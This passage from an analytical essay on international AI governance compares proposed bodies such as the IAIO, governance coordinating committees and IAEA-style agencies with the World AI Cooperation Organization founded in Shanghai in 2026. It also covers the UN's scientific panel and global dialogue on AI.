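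The United States joined GPAI in 2020, which shows that such opposition can change, but Tanner, Kerry and colleagues describe the United States and China moving further apart in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Brazil and Serbia, both GPAI members, were among the 29 countries that signed the agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization in China in July 2026 (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026). Erdélyi and Goldsmith recognized in 2020 that the lead body must reflect "existing power constellations", but they did not explain how one body could do this when the main powers prefer different ones.

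Cihon and colleagues conclude that a central body could be worthwhile if well designed but worse than fragmentation if badly designed. For now, they recommend that someone, perhaps the OECD's Observatory, monitor whether the existing bodies contradict each other, cooperate, and fill the gaps.

Erdélyi and Goldsmith argue for acting early because national laws, once made, are hard to undo. Cihon and colleagues advise waiting because the same is true of international institutions. An informal body with a fixed expiry date would partly address both concerns.

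### Coordination without a regulator

At the same conference, Wallach and Marchant (2018) presented a different plan in *An Agile Ethical/Legal Model for the International and National Governance of AI*. They proposed "governance coordinating committees", which they had first suggested in 2015. They compare such a committee to an orchestra conductor, who coordinates the players without playing their instruments. It would collect information on every significant effort to govern AI, look for gaps and contradictions, warn of new problems, and bring the parties together to solve them. The plan includes a global committee, either within the UN or as a new non-governmental organization, along with national and regional ones.

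Erdélyi and Goldsmith called Wallach and Marchant's proposed committee a similar idea to their own, and both plans rely on soft law and broad participation. They differ mainly in who has authority. The IAIO would issue its own standards, whereas the committee would support other institutions without taking over their authority. Wallach and Marchant expect institutions to stay away from any body that might take over their work, and the IAIO could easily have met with that reaction. By 2020 Erdélyi and Goldsmith had moved some way towards the committee approach, since they now wanted a lead agency to divide the work among existing bodies.

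Wallach and Marchant also explain more fully how voluntary standards could be enforced. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company for deceiving consumers if it breaks its public commitments. Courts can treat a recognized standard as evidence of how careful a company should have been. Insurers can require compliance before they cover a company, and governments can refuse to buy products that do not meet the standard. Research funders and journals can set similar conditions.

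If the firm with the chest-scan software publicly adopts a voluntary testing standard and then skips the tests, it could face consequences even without a treaty. An insurer could cancel its cover, a hospital could stop buying the software, and a patient harmed by a missed cancer could cite the standard in court. These measures put pressure on the firm but do not bind governments. If country A forbids changes to the software and country B requires them every year, no insurer can resolve the conflict. The committee could only point it out and invite the two governments to talk.

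The IAIO could borrow these methods to give its early guidelines some force, and so could GPAI. The methods depend on courts, insurers and consumer agencies, so they would work better in countries where these are stronger. Wallach and Marchant also leave open who would pay for the committees, who would hire their staff, and whether they would have any role in government.

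## Later proposals and the organization founded in Shanghai

Many others proposed international AI bodies after Erdélyi and Goldsmith. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, sorts 49 proposals into seven models by function. An institution might build scientific consensus, build political consensus and set norms, coordinate policy and regulation, enforce standards or restrictions, respond to emergencies, run joint research, or distribute the benefits of AI.

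The Institute classifies the IAIO as a body for political consensus-building and norm-setting. Such bodies give governments a place to work out compromises, and their informal standards can influence states before any treaty exists. This category fits the IAIO's first stage, but with the binding powers that Erdélyi and Goldsmith hoped for later, it would belong with the bodies that coordinate regulation or enforce rules.

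Even in this group the IAIO is slightly unusual, because many proposals for political consensus-building would put AI on the agenda of an existing body, such as the G20. The Institute notes that states now tend to extend existing norms or adapt existing institutions instead of founding new ones, and that the United States has moved towards nonbinding agreements. This supports the change Erdélyi and Goldsmith made in 2020, when they accepted that an existing organization might take the role.

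The Institute found few in-depth critiques of new consensus-building bodies, but the concerns it reports apply to the IAIO. A forum with very broad membership may agree slowly, and only on the weakest standard everyone can accept, while one that excludes important states, especially China, may be ineffective. Agreements may also change little if nobody is required to act on them.

### Designs with stronger powers

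Trager and others proposed a different International AI Organization in 2023. The shared initials are not evidence that Erdélyi and Goldsmith influenced it, and the two bodies would work very differently. According to *International AI Institutions*, each state would set up its own AI regulator, and Trager and others' organization would certify whether the state met international oversight standards. Members would impose trade barriers on uncertified places and on places whose supply chains included AI from uncertified places.

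In the invented chest-scan example, suppose the body certifies countries A and C but not B, whose regulator never checks the software it approves. A and C would then restrict imports of B's software. They would also restrict AI products from a fourth country that built B's software into its scanners. B could regain access by improving its regulator, and the body could monitor the software on B's behalf in the meantime. International inspectors would not need to enter companies in A or C, which would lower the risk of trade secrets leaking.

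This design addresses the cheating that Erdélyi and Goldsmith expected, because a state that ignored the standards would lose customers. But it works only if the members' markets are large. If the United States or China stayed out, the members would have to restrict trade with one of their main suppliers of AI, and many might refuse. The barriers might also conflict with WTO rules, a fear that also held back the negotiators of environmental treaties.

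The legal scholar Simon Chesterman proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. The new agency would have a narrow agenda and enforce it in graduated steps. Its main prohibition would cover lethal autonomous weapons without meaningful human control and AI systems that people might be unable to control or contain. It would write safety standards, share information about such systems, warn of emergencies and develop the forensic ability to trace who was responsible for them. Chesterman also suggested learning from the IAEA's Board of Governors, which oversees that agency's work continuously, while its general conference meets only once a year.

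Chesterman would start with weapons, where Erdélyi and Goldsmith thought states would be least willing to give up control. A narrow prohibition is easier to define than rules for AI in general, but states that lead in military AI have the most to lose from it. Nuclear-style inspection would also be less effective for AI, because inspectors can measure uranium, but a company can copy software and leave them little to find.

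The Advanced AI Governance Organization proposed by Ho and others is closer to what Erdélyi and Goldsmith imagined their organization growing into. It would set standards for advanced AI, help states apply them, and possibly monitor compliance through self-reporting or inspections of large data centres. Ho and others expected it would be hard to update standards quickly enough and to persuade states to take part. Unlike these proposals, Bayer's 2025 proposal names a leader. It chooses the European Union, although Erdélyi and Goldsmith had ruled out regional bodies for that role.

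### How WAICO came about

Governments have agreed to found only one new organization, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed it on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* reports that no country formally announced it would join until the signing ceremony almost a year later.

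Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that eight more countries signed later that month, Dominica on 30 July and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam on 31 July.

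A signature usually shows that a government intends to join a treaty, and ratification then binds the state, though one ratification is rarely enough to bring a treaty with many parties into force. The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress (2026) ratified the agreement on 6 November. Three days later, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China was the first to do so and that WAICO had 38 founding members, as Cao and Sun (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua in *Foreign Ministry: More Countries Welcome to Join the World AI Cooperation Organization*. Guo also said that China would keep working to bring the organization into operation, so WAICO was not yet operating.

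### What the agreement sets up

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization that will promote cooperation on AI and its global governance. Its seat is in Shanghai. SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standardization for European standards bodies, reports in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* that WAICO's first priority is to build capacity in developing countries through training, joint research and policy exchanges. WAICO will also match countries that need AI technology with those that supply it, encourage open-source projects, and support the UN's work on AI.

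WAICO's main functions also include harmonizing technical standards and making AI systems work together, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states.

The agreement creates only two organs, a Council and a Secretariat. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, explains that the Council makes the decisions and elects its chair at an annual plenary session, taking fair geographical distribution into account. The agreement does not specify the chair's powers, which Magliveras expects the Council to settle in its rules of procedure. The Secretariat carries out the Council's decisions. According to SESEC, the Council may also set up working groups and subsidiary bodies, and may admit other states and intergovernmental organizations as observers.

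The Council can make decisions only if at least two-thirds of the member states attend, and Magliveras thinks the article on decisions may cause problems in the early stages. If all 38 founding members ratify, at least 26 will have to attend. Many of the founding members are poor countries with few AI specialists to send.

WAICO's treaty makes it a formal organization, but it can still produce soft law. China's foreign ministry, SESEC and the RCC mention no court, inspections or penalties in their accounts of the agreement. Short accounts can leave out legal duties, but it would be surprising if they left out powers like these. WAICO's rules therefore seem weak on delegation, one of Abbott and Snidal's three measures, and any standards it writes will probably be voluntary unless members agree otherwise.

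Jianyun Huang, a legal researcher at Sun Yat-sen University in China, proposes a much stronger WAICO in *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026). It would set binding standards for high-risk AI, monitor compliance and settle disputes. It would also have a fund for technology transfer, a shared pool of computing power, and a council that gave affected communities and developers an equal voice with governments. These are Huang's recommendations rather than terms of the agreement.

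Under Huang's proposal, states would first agree on a general framework treaty and later add protocols with specific duties, as consensus allowed. Huang also describes a modest obligation from civil aviation, where a state may depart from an international standard but must notify the International Civil Aviation Organization of the difference. A similar rule would let country B keep its own requirements for the chest-scan software, while A and C would at least know about them.

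### The six choices applied to WAICO

Erdélyi and Goldsmith expected an AI body to begin with flexible, nonbinding commitments. WAICO's founders established it through a binding treaty, but its main activities, such as training courses for officials, leave members free to write their own AI laws.

WAICO's authority is close to what Erdélyi and Goldsmith predicted. SESEC reports that WAICO upholds respect for national sovereignty, which is also a principle of the Global AI Governance Initiative that China proposed in 2023. The Council can make decisions for the organization, but this is a much narrower power than supervising how members regulate AI. The Council's authority over members depends largely on whether its decisions bind those that voted against them.

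Governments probably also keep control of information. Members can choose what to share in policy exchanges and joint research, and open-source software lets them exchange technology without revealing their security plans. Enforcing a treaty would require more information than members choose to share. If country B promised to test its medical software and did not, the others might never find out by exchanging policy papers.

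WAICO fits Erdélyi and Goldsmith's expectations least well on bargaining costs, since it went from public proposal to signed treaty in under a year. But the treaty apparently imposes few obligations on its members, and the governments most likely to object did not take part, so this speed is weak evidence of how long a demanding treaty that included the United States would take. Ratification also adds a delay that an informal body avoids, and even China, the country keenest on WAICO, took almost four months to ratify.

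WAICO's administration is small for a treaty organization, but its permanent secretariat and headquarters are more than Erdélyi and Goldsmith wanted at first. The advantage is that WAICO has staff to draft standards and organize consultations, and the Council can add working groups.

The last choice is between routine work and managing uncertainty. Running training programmes and matching suppliers with buyers is mostly routine, whereas Erdélyi and Goldsmith thought a new AI body should first help states cope with surprises. New working groups could help WAICO respond to surprises, but its Council, which needs two-thirds of its members present, may be slow in an emergency.

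WAICO combines a formal organization with mostly soft methods, a mixture that Erdélyi and Goldsmith did not plan for. GATT was almost the reverse, with binding rules and a weak institution. WAICO's members could adopt stricter rules later without founding a new body, but an organization built around respect for sovereignty may attract governments that do not want such rules.

### Host, members and purpose

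Erdélyi and Goldsmith asked for a neutral host in 2020, and Shanghai is not one. China proposed WAICO, hosts it, was the first to ratify the agreement and is one of the world's leading AI powers. A government that competes with China in AI has good reason to worry about who hires the staff and prepares the agenda, although a host does not automatically control an organization and the Council's chair may come from another country.

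SESEC lists 37 members of the organization, with 16 in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. It cites a Chinese estimate that they cover nearly half the world's territory and population, though about 1.4 billion of those people live in China. The list does not include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, India or any member of the European Union.

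Most members of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) belong to the OECD, but none of WAICO's do. SESEC reports that any state can join WAICO, whereas GPAI screens its applicants. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both organizations and could carry proposals between them.

WAICO also differs from the IAIO in putting access to AI ahead of common standards, a reasonable priority for a country with few AI systems to regulate. The two aims overlap in training, because WAICO's courses could produce the intermediaries that Erdélyi and Goldsmith thought countries need to put international norms into practice.

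Suppose country B joins WAICO, while A and C belong only to GPAI. B's hospitals might get a cheap open-source model for reading chest scans, with training for the radiologists. If the model came with a technical standard, B's regulator might adopt that standard because the hospitals already used it. B would have better care and a clearer rule. But B would have adopted the rule because it came with the model, without negotiating with A and C, and the firm that sells in all three countries might still need separate products.

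Industry and academia have no clear place in WAICO's formal structure. The observers SESEC mentions are states and intergovernmental organizations. Companies will presumably take part in WAICO's technical projects, where they may have influence without the open consultation that Erdélyi and Goldsmith wanted.

### Arguments for and against WAICO

WAICO's supporters mainly argue that it would improve developing countries' representation in AI governance. *Global AI Governance Depends on Action*, published in the Chinese newspaper *Economic Daily* (2026), describes AI governance as badly fragmented, with developing countries seriously under-represented. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has invited all countries to join and presents the organization as a place to build trust and consensus. Huang adds that equal standing in the plenary would give poorer states some leverage over the countries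 that lead in AI.

The complaint about representation is fair, and GPAI's membership is evidence for it. A government in Zambia or Laos that wants a say in AI policy gains a vote in WAICO, which deals with little besides AI. Whether the vote matters depends on what the Council decides and whether anyone outside WAICO takes notice.

The argument about fragmentation is weaker. WAICO would reduce fragmentation among its members if they adopted common standards, but it may increase fragmentation worldwide because governments can now choose it over forums they dislike. According to *International AI Institutions*, the researcher von Ingersleben found that technical experts from rival countries, including the United States and China, readily cooperate in transnational standards organizations, while their governments are much less willing to agree on ethical standards. If WAICO wrote its own technical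 standards instead of supporting shared ones, it could fragment the part of AI governance where cooperation already works.

SESEC raises a related concern that most members, because they have limited technology of their own, may adopt Chinese-led standards in practice, whatever the agreement says about openness. It treats this as an open question and compares WAICO with the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad. One test will be whether the Council ever adopts a standard that Chinese companies oppose.

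The absence of the other major AI powers limits WAICO more than anything in its design. It cannot settle a conflict between Chinese and American rules if only China takes part, and it can influence companies in California only through its members' markets. A forum for developing countries can do useful work without the United States, but WAICO does not yet bring together the countries that write the most important AI policies, which Erdélyi and Goldsmith wanted their organization to coordinate.

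### The United Nations

The UN has a better claim to include everyone. In August 2025, the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts assess the evidence on AI's risks and opportunities, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss policy. The Dialogue serves a similar function to the IAIO's first stage, but it is a series of meetings rather than a separate organization. WAICO is meant to complement this work, since its priorities include helping to carry out the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement that called for both the Panel and the Dialogue.

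The panel resembles the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments. *International AI Institutions* reports doubt about copying that model for AI. Almost two decades of international scientific assessments preceded the climate panel, and researchers agree much less about some of AI's risks. Companies also restrict access to much of the data a panel would need.

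Participation has been wide, but governments still disagree. TNW reported that at a UN dialogue in July 2026, the United States argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap open-source models as a public good that could reduce inequality. The two governments were preparing for their first official talks on AI under President Trump.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended WAICO's signing ceremony, but he later called for a wider agreement. On 23 November 2026 he urged countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). WAICO's founders took about a year to produce a treaty that seems to demand little, and they did not have to persuade the United States.
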